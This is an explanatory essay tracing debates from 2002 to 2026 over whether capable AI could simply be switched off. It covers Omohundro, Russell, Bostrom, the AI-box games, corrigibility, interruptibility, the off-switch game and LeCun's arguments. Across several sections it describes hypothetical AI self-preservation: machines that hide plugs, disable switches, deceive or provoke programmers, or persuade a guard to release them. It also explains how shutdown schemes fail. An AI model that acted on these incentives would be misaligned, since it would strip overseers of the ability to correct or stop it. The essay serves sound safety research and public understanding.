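In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, Muehlhauser (2015) began a list of detailed answers to named critics and later extended it. The list includes replies to the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, but none to Schmidt, Obama or Booch. One reason may be that a joke or a rhetorical question gives a critic little to analyse. Another may be that Bostrom had already answered the general claim in a 2015 TED talk. A university course later asked students to read Obama's lines about the power cord alongside Bostrom's chapter on the control problem and consider how they relate (AI Pavilion, *Week 7*).

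## Why critics said a capable machine would avoid being switched off, 2002 to 2017

Obama and Booch assumed that a machine would leave its off switch alone, and Schmidt described the alternative as a movie scenario. Critics had disputed this assumption for years. Their argument applies even to a machine with no malice or wish to live, and its standard example is a chess-playing robot.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

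Stephen Omohundro, an American AI researcher, presented "The Basic AI Drives" in 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Omohundro (2008) claimed that a chess robot will resist being turned off unless its designers take special precautions. Another speaker, the roboticist Ron Arkin, had ended a talk about the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. According to *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro answered that even chess robots could do harm.

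1. The designers give the robot a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes. This one awards points for winning games of chess.
2. The robot predicts where each available action would lead, and takes the one with the highest expected score.
3. If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so any future in which that happens scores badly.
4. One of the available actions, such as hiding the plug, makes unplugging less likely.
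5. The robot takes that action unless it costs more games than it saves.

A small calculation makes the last step clearer. Say the robot can expect to win 100 games if it keeps running, there is a 10% chance that somebody will unplug it before it starts, and hiding the plug removes that risk but takes up the time of two wins. Leaving the plug alone is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 wins, and hiding it is worth 98. In general, the robot hides the plug whenever

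c < p × G,

where c is the cost of hiding it, p is the chance of being unplugged and G is what the robot would achieve if it kept running. Survival has no value of its own in this calculation. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, and it matters only because the robot wins no games while it is off.

*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, directly addresses the off-switch reply. It reports that when nervous onlookers ask roboticists about safety, a common answer is "We can always unplug it!", but it names no one who said this. It defines a "drive" as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it, which leaves open the possibility that designers could build in something that does.

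In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled expecting people to respond by working out how to design safe systems. Instead, some people in his audiences stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the idea and explaining it to friends.

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In a 2016 article for Scientific American, he wrote that a machine would want to preserve itself because it cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, not because the wish is innate or put there by people. A robot told only to fetch coffee would therefore have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

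Russell made this point directly after quoting Wiener's advice to be sure of the purpose put into a machine. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory is ruined because he doesn't know that he should stop it. Russell added the difficulty that a robot's owner may know he should stop it and find that the switch no longer works. This directly answers the argument that machines would have no motive to resist being switched off, including LeCun's claim that they would have no such goals unless people built them in.

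### Three premises that can fail

The argument depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that the machine has a stable goal which a shutdown would frustrate, that it can foresee the shutdown, and that it can act to prevent it.

A shutdown interferes with a machine's goal only if the machine still has work to do towards it. A program that answers one question and then stops loses nothing if somebody turns it off afterwards. Designers might also give a machine a goal that includes stopping on request. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave a reason to expect capable machines to have stable goals. If a machine maximises some utility function, replacing that function with another will usually lead to a worse score by the original, so the machine has an incentive to prevent the change. But this reasoning assumes a machine that already maximises a fixed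 utility function, and a real system may behave much less consistently.

A machine can plan ahead without foreseeing that it could be switched off. AlphaGo had a stable goal of a sort, since it always played to win, but it looked ahead only to positions on a Go board. It had no representation of the building it ran in or the people who could turn it off. However, a machine that has been shut down many times can learn by trial and error to avoid the situations in which shutdowns happen, even without foreseeing them.

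Soares and colleagues granted that simple agents are easy to program to shut down at the press of a button, and that people could stop the AI systems of 2015 and modify them however they liked. They therefore did not disagree with Schmidt about the machines of his day. They expected trouble only once an agent was capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, manipulating the programmers, or building other agents without a button.

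A machine that can interfere with its switch may still have no reason to do so if interfering has a large downside or is likely to fail. Russell left this out of his strongest statement of the argument, which the forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. He described a model in which a robot is rewarded only for coffee and has a button that disables the one person who might switch it off. He said the robot will press the button, however small the chance that the person would switch it off. This is correct if pressing the button has no downside, because any chance of being switched off is then reason enough to press it. In a laboratory where people inspect the machine and punish tampering, the downside may be large.

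### Bostrom's public answer and the AI-box experiments

Nick Bostrom answered the off-switch argument in a TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), a year before the dismissals of 2016. He imagined somebody saying that if a computer started sticking electrodes into people's faces, we would just shut it off. He replied that this was not necessarily easy if people had grown dependent on the system, and asked where the off switch to the internet was. He also asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked the off switch to humanity, since they certainly had reasons. He answered that humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence could do this much better than we can.

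IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reported Bostrom as saying that the first such machine would be impossible to switch off, but it quoted him as saying only that switching it off would not necessarily be easy.

The comparison with the internet works better for a system that has spread through the economy than for one that a single company runs in its own data centre.

The comparison with chimpanzees is memorable but inexact. People will have built an AI system, chosen its goals and tested it before release, while chimpanzees did none of this with humans. The comparison is a good reason not to count on outwitting a superintelligence that is already working against us, but it doesn't show that engineers could not have prevented the conflict.

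People who trusted isolation more than an off switch argued similarly that an AI could do no harm if it was sealed in a "box" and could only exchange text with a human guard. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to find out whether a superintelligence could talk its guard into letting it out by playing the AI himself. According to his web page on the experiment, Nathan Russell played the guard in March and David McFadzean in July. They agreed on few rules beforehand except secrecy and a minimum of two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the guard $10 or $20 if the guard did not let him out.

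In July 2002, a correspondent wrote that Yudkowsky had talked his way out both times and asked him to share the conversations. Yudkowsky (2002) answered that they were still secret because he did not want readers to look through them and decide that they themselves would not have been convinced. He later wrote that he had played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two.

The games are weak evidence because there were only a handful, the same person played the AI in all of them, and the guards knew that letting him out would hurt nobody. Because the transcripts are unpublished, outsiders can't tell what persuaded the guards or whether it would work on anyone else. When another correspondent suggested letting third parties question the guard in public before the game, Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and said he would propose it next time. The games suggest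 that a person who firmly intends to keep a box shut may still open it. They provide little evidence of how often this would happen, or of how a guard whose only job is to press a switch would behave.

### Corrigibility and the value of a shutdown

A more powerful switch does not solve the problem. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, imagined somebody with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. He wrote that the AI would only have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. He suggested making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to seize control of them.

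Soares and colleagues, who included both Armstrong and Yudkowsky, developed this idea and introduced the term corrigibility for the broader aim. At a minimum, they wrote, a corrigible system

- tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers;
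- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to prevent every attempt to fire him, perhaps through legal technicalities or by manipulating colleagues. The employer's right to fire him is of little use, and so is a working off switch if the system can keep people from using it.

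Soares and colleagues studied a simplified case in which an agent with a shutdown button acts once, its programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The ideal utility function would make the agent shut down when they press the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. It would also ensure that any successors the agent built also obeyed the button, and would otherwise let the agent do its work.

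The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when its programmers press a button, but the size of the reward affects whether the agent has a reason to manipulate them. For example, normal work might be worth 10, and the programmers might have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can lower this chance to 10% by deceiving them or raise it to 90% by provoking them. Either manipulation reduces the value of its normal work to 9.

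| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Prevent the press | Provoke the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent that gets no reward for shutting down will deceive the programmers, and one that gets a reward of 20 will provoke them into shutting it down. The second could be worse, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to make people press it. Shutting down must be worth exactly as much as normal work for the agent to have no reason to interfere. If manipulating people reduces the agent's reward, a value close to this is also enough.

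*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) later defended the option that looks most dangerous in the table, building an AI whose goal is to be shut down. If such an AI escaped control and reached its own shutdown button, it would shut itself down, which would also warn people about what it could do. The paper argues that the danger of the AI manipulating people into shutting it down is less serious than Soares and colleagues had supposed.

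In practice, the value of normal work keeps changing. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has much more to lose from a shutdown. Armstrong's method, called utility indifference, therefore adjusts the reward as it goes along. If the programmers press the button, the agent receives its usual reward for shutting down plus a correction,

f = E[value of normal work if nobody presses] − E[reward for shutting down if somebody presses],

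where E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. After the correction, the agent can expect exactly the same value whether or not anybody presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent in their model would then shut down after a press, and would not pay any cost, however small, merely to make a press more or less likely.

They also found that the method fails in two other ways. One appears when the agent writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, but it will not do so if that is even slightly inconvenient, because the correction compensates it for whatever it loses if they keep running. The agent itself would then shut down on command while its bulldozers kept moving.

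The other failure involves a coin toss. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected value is 5 if it just watches the coin. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only after heads, so the average value without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. This doubles the agent's expected value without changing the coin. A more capable agent of this kind might take wild gambles and arrange to have itself shut down whenever it loses.

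Soares and colleagues also saw little promise in penalizing the agent for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, because it would then search for ways to influence people that the penalties did not cover. They compared this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

They concluded that the problem was wide open. It wasn't even clear what shutting down should mean for an agent constructing a building, since stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby. They stressed that these were toy models meant to improve understanding, and that they did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents. Their failed attempts do not prove that no solution exists.

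### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, the "big red button" paper that journalists cited against Schmidt in June 2016, dealt with machines that learn by trial and error. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind wrote it with Armstrong. It gave the example of a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. The robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box and 1 for carrying one in, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing.

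In simplified terms, an outdoor job now yields an average reward of only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, which its owner never wanted. The lower reward is enough to make it avoid the place where people interrupt it, even though it has no knowledge that it could be switched off and no goal of surviving.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that people could interrupt repeatedly without this effect. Roughly, they called a learner safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it comes to act as well as a learner that would never be interrupted again. Each interruption, which they did not hide from the robot, takes over its behaviour for a while, as if the robot had decided to act differently. At first, the interruptions must succeed only some of the time, so that the robot can explore enough to learn its task, but they may become increasingly reliable.

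Whether a learner meets this condition can depend on one detail of how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep a table of values, with one entry for each action in each situation. After taking an action, both methods move its entry towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the **best** next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action **actually taken**

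Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a person forces the robot to stop, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken, while Sarsa uses the value of stopping. As a result, only Sarsa learns that situations in which people interrupt it are bad.

Orseau and Armstrong showed the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a small example in which γ is 0.5, so each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. A robot can earn 1 at every step by entering a state where people may interrupt it. Without interruptions, this is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, but if people interrupt it at least half the time, the value falls to 1.75 or less. If the robot stays away, it earns 0.9 at every step, which is worth 1.8. Sarsa learns to stay away because 1.8 is more than 1.75. Q-learning still compares 1.8 with 2, so it keeps entering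 the state. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating the table with an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the one forced on it.

Orseau and Armstrong presented their work partly as a counterexample to Omohundro and Bostrom. They proved that even an ideal agent, which learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. Great intelligence therefore does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. However, no real computer could run this ideal agent, and the proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa require a finite environment and an agent that tries every action in every situation infinitely often.

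The framework also assumes that the interruption mechanism works and that the designers chose the right reward. It removes a bias from the robot's learning but gives the robot no reason to repair a broken button. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether all learning methods could easily be made safe in this way. One doubtful case they mentioned was policy search, which adjusts a machine's behaviour directly.

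### The off-switch game

A machine might do more than tolerate a shutdown if it treated the human's decision as useful information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, studied a robot that is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The person knows U, and the robot knows only how likely the different values are. The robot has three options:

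- act at once, bypassing the person, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to permit it or switch the robot off.

A rational person permits the action only if U is positive. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], since the person gets U when it is good and 0 when it is bad. Without asking, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0), because it has to choose between acting and switching off on the basis of the average. The basic result is that

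E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose U, the action's value to the person, is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore gains 4 by letting the person decide whether to switch it off. It defers because it aims to do what is good for the person and is unsure what that is, so it needs no rule telling it to obey.

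People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

The value of deferring falls to 2 when e is 0.4, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. If the person errs more often, the robot does better by ignoring them. A person who presses the switch at random is wrong half the time, which makes deferring worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared such a press to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about whether its plan was good.

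The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. The next table keeps the values of +10 and −10 but changes the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Error rate at which deferring gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

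In this example, the robot gains by deferring only if the person is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess would be. A robot that is certain has no incentive to defer, and if there is any chance that the person will err, it has an incentive to disable the switch. This is troubling if machines become better informed than their supervisors, but it is sometimes what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

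Their own model of human error was more realistic than a fixed rate, since it made mistakes more likely when little was at stake. They assumed that the robot's beliefs about U followed a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and found that the incentive to defer is

σ² × (how closely the person's decisions follow U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot).

The robot's incentive to defer to a person grows with its own uncertainty and with the person's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later worked out what the robot does for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It called the original game's assumptions about beliefs and error typically unrealistic, but kept the idea that a machine's uncertainty could make it defer.

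Designers can't solve the problem simply by making a robot as unsure as possible. A robot that is much less certain than its evidence warrants will be easy to correct but not very useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also noted that their game is played only once and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about U in another way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. They left the effects of an error in the robot's model to future work.

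### When the designers have made a mistake

That last limitation is serious, because people need an off switch most when the design has gone wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens to robots of this kind when a programmer makes an error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which it is and can advise the robot. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has got a sign wrong, so that the robot counts the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. A robot with this fault calculates that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that path whatever the person says.

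The fault and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which contributes −0.05 × 50 = −2.5 to the average. Even if every other case had the maximum value of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot is still uncertain, but both possibilities it considers are wrong, so the person's order to stop cannot change its choice.

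Carey then tried forcing the robot to stop on command. The person can now order the robot to take the safe path, then order a shutdown if it disobeys. This yields 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the button takes effect if it can, and the expected loss then returns.

A simple form of utility indifference did not reliably solve this either, because trivial differences in circumstances decided whether people kept control. If bypassing the button left the robot slightly worse off, it accepted the shutdown. If bypassing the button brought a small benefit, for instance because the robot could use the button's parts for something else, it avoided the shutdown.

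Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough. They imagined a machine that is unsure how to maximise people's inner satisfaction and tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would readily learn from people's reactions to the drugs but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

The results of the off-switch game still hold when the robot's model is right, but Carey's objection shows that they cannot replace a switch of last resort. He recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously, that would work even if they had made large mistakes elsewhere in the system. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thought such a system was quite feasible, though he did not build one.

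In July 2026, researchers were still working on machines that infer what people want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person's action is the best choice under two different goals, a robot that interprets the action in the standard way may be unable to tell which goal the person has, even if the person never makes a mistake.

### What this means for the dismissals

These works show that if a machine pursues a lasting goal and can affect its own off switch, engineers have to design it to accept being shut down. They have to decide what value the machine's objective gives to being stopped, how the machine learns from interruptions, and what happens if they have made a mistake. The people who dismissed the danger in 2016 took the off switch for granted. Booch's assurance that "we can always unplug them" assumes that somebody will have done this work successfully for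 every future system.

These works do not, however, show that any particular system will resist. They describe simplified agents whose goals and choices a researcher specified in advance, and several of those agents accept shutdown. Language models instead learn their behavior through training, and researchers only later tested how they behave when told they will be shut down. Omohundro's chess robot would hide its plug because of the way he defined it. Whether a real machine would do the same depends on what its training taught it to pursue, what it knows about the switch and what it can access.

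## Yann LeCun and the data centre with an off switch, 2019 to 2023

Yann LeCun had perhaps the strongest technical credentials of the people who said dangerous AI could simply be switched off. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He also argued with his critics in public, so his reasoning is easier to examine than that of people who offered only a joke or a single line in a talk.

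### Whether a machine needs a survival instinct

In September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion article in Scientific American, that AI would have no motive to take over. They wrote that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, they argued, but AI systems never went through natural selection. Even if superintelligent robots fought a third world war, they wrote, the robots would "remain under our command".

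This explains why a machine would lack an instinct to survive, but the argument from instrumental goals does not depend on one. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, the commenter Elliot Olds made this objection, using the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Russell added his example of the coffee robot, which disables the person who might switch it off. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the discussion.

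LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but gave them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He had in effect granted that a bad objective could make a machine protect itself, but not that anyone would build such a machine.

LeCun still thought the effect would be weak. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, he wrote, it has no further reason to preserve itself and its owner can turn it off. This is true, but an owner who sees something going wrong needs to stop the robot while it is working, and Olds's stock-market machine never finishes its work. LeCun also argued that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in ones, since orangutans are intelligent but do not try to dominate each other. But an orangutan that does not try to dominate others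 will still flee from a hunter, and that much self-preservation is enough to make a machine hard to switch off.

Zador asked why a robot's best plan would be to kill people, who might retaliate. He added that an all-powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. Zador had given a good reason to doubt that robots would kill people, but people still couldn't switch off the robot he described.

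Russell had shown only that disabling the person is the best plan in a model he had defined, while Zador was asking how often such situations would arise in reality. In a later review, the researcher who blogs as turntrout wrote that they should have been debating how likely seeking power is to be the best strategy, given the environment and objectives a machine is likely to have.

### Whether designers would correct a bad objective in time

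LeCun expected designers to put safeguards into a machine's objective and to include a way to add more when it misbehaved in unforeseen ways. In his view, leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes. He argued that people had shaped each other's behaviour for millennia through education and law, and that machines would be much easier to control because engineers could change their objectives directly.

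Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, likewise asked why anyone would build machines whose values did not match ours. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute replied that there were too many exceptions to write into an objective one by one, and that people had strong economic reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough. Russell said that people were building such machines all the time, for example social media systems that maximised clicks.

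LeCun then used his own employer as an example of successful correction. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because Facebook's system was not especially intelligent but reached billions of people for hours every day, and the company had given it the wrong objective. Facebook had been able to change that objective, but the system belonged to a corporation built to maximise profit, which, Russell wrote, "means we cannot switch it off".

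The Facebook example supports both men's arguments. The company corrected its system, as LeCun expected, but only after billions of people had been using it. Fixing mistakes after release is acceptable when a society can recover from them. LeCun noted that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. Engineers could learn from those accidents because each one harmed a limited number of people.

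By the end, LeCun and Russell were closer than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective. He thought they still disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a machine that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective they could not change. But a machine that maximises its objective has a reason to prevent such a change, as Soares and colleagues had argued in 2015, whereas a car has no reason to interfere with its brakes. LeCun pointed out that engineers could physically modify a machine's firmware, but he did not explain why a very capable machine would let them.

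Bengio took a position between LeCun's and Russell's. He agreed that people have much more control over machines' objectives than over other people's, but he worried that as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems gained power, a bad objective would do more damage and leave people less time and warning to react. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not willing to accept the remaining risk.

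Bengio meant the chance of solving the problem as a whole. If the figure applied to each powerful machine separately, and the machines failed independently, the chance that all of 1,000 machines were safe would be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Real machines would not be independent, since engineers can apply one repair to all of them. But the machines might also share an undiscovered fault.

### Whether a second machine could restrain the first

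LeCun had two further defences in case the safeguards failed. First, he argued that even the most intelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack because of its size and needs, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. This is a broader form of the argument that people could cut the machine's power. Second, he proposed building another machine solely to neutralise the faulty one. He claimed that it would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones".

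That rule has exceptions, such as the general language models that have overtaken many programs built for a single language task. A guard machine might also have fewer resources if the faulty machine had been gathering them unnoticed, and the guard's designers would still have to specify what counts as dangerous behaviour. Bengio suspected that Russell's objection to this plan was that armed guard machines could have bad objectives too. LeCun answered that the guards would be more like police than soldiers, with authority over AI systems only. That describes their intended role, but designers could make the same kind of mistake with a guard's objective as with the first machine's.

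LeCun also proposed using AI to set the objectives of other AI. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces output such as images and another judges whether it looks real. Bengio, one of the inventors of this method, warned that such judges tend to be biased, and that if the judge stays fixed, the other network eventually produces only one kind of output. He was not afraid of the research this would require, but he thought it was not too early to start.

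### Two kinds of machine

Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides had different machines in mind. Russell was arguing about any system that optimises a fixed, known objective. He said this covered nearly all AI of the time, and asked what would happen if engineers kept the same approach and made the systems more capable.

LeCun replied that essentially none of the AI systems of 2019 were autonomous. He said engineers trained a system to optimise an objective before it was used, and it then did its task without regard to that objective, so it could not depart from the behaviour it had learned. Machines that could invent new strategies for reaching an objective existed in games and simple simulations, but nobody had a good design for one that could do so in the real world. Without even the beginnings of a design, he wrote, the participants in the debate were "arguing about the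 sex of angels".

A program that labels photographs fits both descriptions. Its training optimises a fixed objective, but in use it only labels photographs and could not defend itself. LeCun was therefore right that the systems of 2019 would not resist being switched off. But Russell was warning about a future in which engineers had built the autonomous machine that LeCun said did not exist.

### What LeCun said in June 2023

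LeCun explicitly mentioned an off switch in Paris on 13 June 2023, when Meta presented its latest AI research to the press. According to Taylor, he agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, but not for many years. On whether AI would take over the world, he said, "It’s still going to run on a data center somewhere with an off switch".

Digital Trends and TechSpot both credit the BBC for LeCun's remarks, but they disagree about what kind of AI he said could be switched off. Digital Trends says he meant "even a highly advanced AI system", while TechSpot says he meant an AI as powerful as a rat's brain, which gradual progress might produce. The second claim is much weaker, because few people fear that an AI at that level could not be switched off.

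TechSpot's version fits better with what LeCun told The Hub, a Canadian news site, nine days later, before the Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. He said engineers would first build systems considerably less intelligent than people and run them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where they could turn them off. They would then make the systems smarter step by step. On this account, people need the switch while they learn to build a safe machine, and would not have to rely on it against a hostile superintelligence.

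LeCun argued that progress would be gradual, that people would physically control the hardware, and that developers would not build an unsafe system. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others were true.

### Gradual progress

LeCun told The Hub that it was science fiction to imagine people turning on a machine and finding that it had instantly far surpassed human intelligence. *Munk Debate on AI*, a commentary posted on LessWrong, distinguishes his view from that of his debating partner, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thought superhuman AI was too distant to take seriously for now. LeCun claimed that engineers could make it safe as they developed it.

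This was the best of his three claims, since people who can make harmless mistakes with weak systems have many chances to learn. But those lessons help only if they also apply to stronger systems. A weak system may accept being switched off only because it cannot resist, and in that case even a thousand successful shutdowns would be little evidence of how a system that could resist would behave.

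The physicist Max Tegmark, one of LeCun's opponents in the debate, answered the comparison with rats in his own interview with The Hub. He said that GPT-4 could translate English into Chinese and turn a lullaby into a sonnet, which rats cannot do. An AI system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse than a rat at others, so even if progress is gradual, people may not see a clear moment when the system becomes too capable for their existing precautions.

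Hinton and Bengio disagreed with LeCun about how much time was left. LeCun told The Hub that Hinton had recently shortened his estimate for human-level AI from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. According to Digital Trends, Bengio thought the systems of 2023 were nowhere near posing an existential risk but saw too much uncertainty about the next few years. Both points leave less time for the gradual testing LeCun relied on, though neither shows that an off switch would fail.

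### Control of the hardware

The claim about data centres was true of any system that ran only on its developer's machines, but Meta was giving many of its models away. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, recalled that the company had meant to release its language model LLaMA only to selected researchers. The entire model soon leaked online, so Meta could no longer switch it off, and many other people had used it since.

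That did not make LLaMA dangerous, and a much more capable model might need hardware that few people have. But LeCun supported open release, so he could not rely on one company to switch a model off. When The Hub asked about people who would use AI to do harm, he replied that the good people were more numerous and better funded, and would have more powerful AI. This applied his 2019 argument about guard machines to a whole society, and it doesn't depend on anyone switching off the attackers' machines.

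### Whether developers hold back

If a system proves unsafe, LeCun said, "you just don’t build it". Kahn, who attended the event in Paris, reported that LeCun said people were "not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested. LeCun also thought nobody would buy a dangerous AI. He gave The Hub the example of nuclear-powered cars and rockets, which engineers seriously considered in the 1950s but abandoned as too dangerous.

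But the rocket project he named, Project Orion, ended partly because a 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions in space. Governments played a large part in that restraint, whereas LeCun opposed many proposals to regulate AI. His other favourite example was the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make one safe, but engineers later made them extremely reliable. Aviation also has strict regulators. Tegmark made a similar point about medicine. He told The Hub that drug companies had also asked for trust until scandals led governments to impose safety checks. He said commercial pressure had already led AI companies to ignore advice not to connect powerful systems to the internet or teach them to code.

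LeCun's opinion of language models tests his claim about restraint. He told The Hub that models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that they would disappear within five years, replaced by better systems. Kahn quotes him as agreeing with people who called them unsafe: "They are right. It's not. But it's also not the future". Yet Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told employees the week before that the company would put generative AI into all its products.

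LeCun's own company was going ahead with a technology that he, its chief AI scientist, considered unsafe by design. He could fairly answer that these models were unsafe only in the sense of being unreliable and hard to control, and that nobody had given them unlimited power. But if developers stop only when a danger is obvious and severe, they may stop too late for the kind of system his critics feared.

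### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun has since left Meta, and by December 2025 he was preparing his own start-up, according to Smith (2025) in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he is reported as saying that Meta's AI organisation had turned in 2025 to catching up on language models because its people were convinced that larger ones would lead to general AI. He had publicly rejected that belief, but he said the bigger issue was that the industrial uses he had in mind did not suit Meta's business. Meta was thus putting more effort into the kind of system he had expected developers to abandon.

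LeCun still thinks larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He said the same in TIME's *Yann LeCun* in 2023, calling them an "off-ramp" from the road to truly intelligent machines. At the VivaTech trade fair, he acknowledged that they were useful for translation and writing code, according to Iakovou's *Yann LeCun wants to move artificial intelligence beyond the monoculture of LLMs*. His start-up, AMI Labs, works instead on world models, which learn to predict how the physical world behaves.

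He also still rejects fears of extinction. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls them wrong and "extremely destructive", and says they have left a small proportion of high school students depressed.

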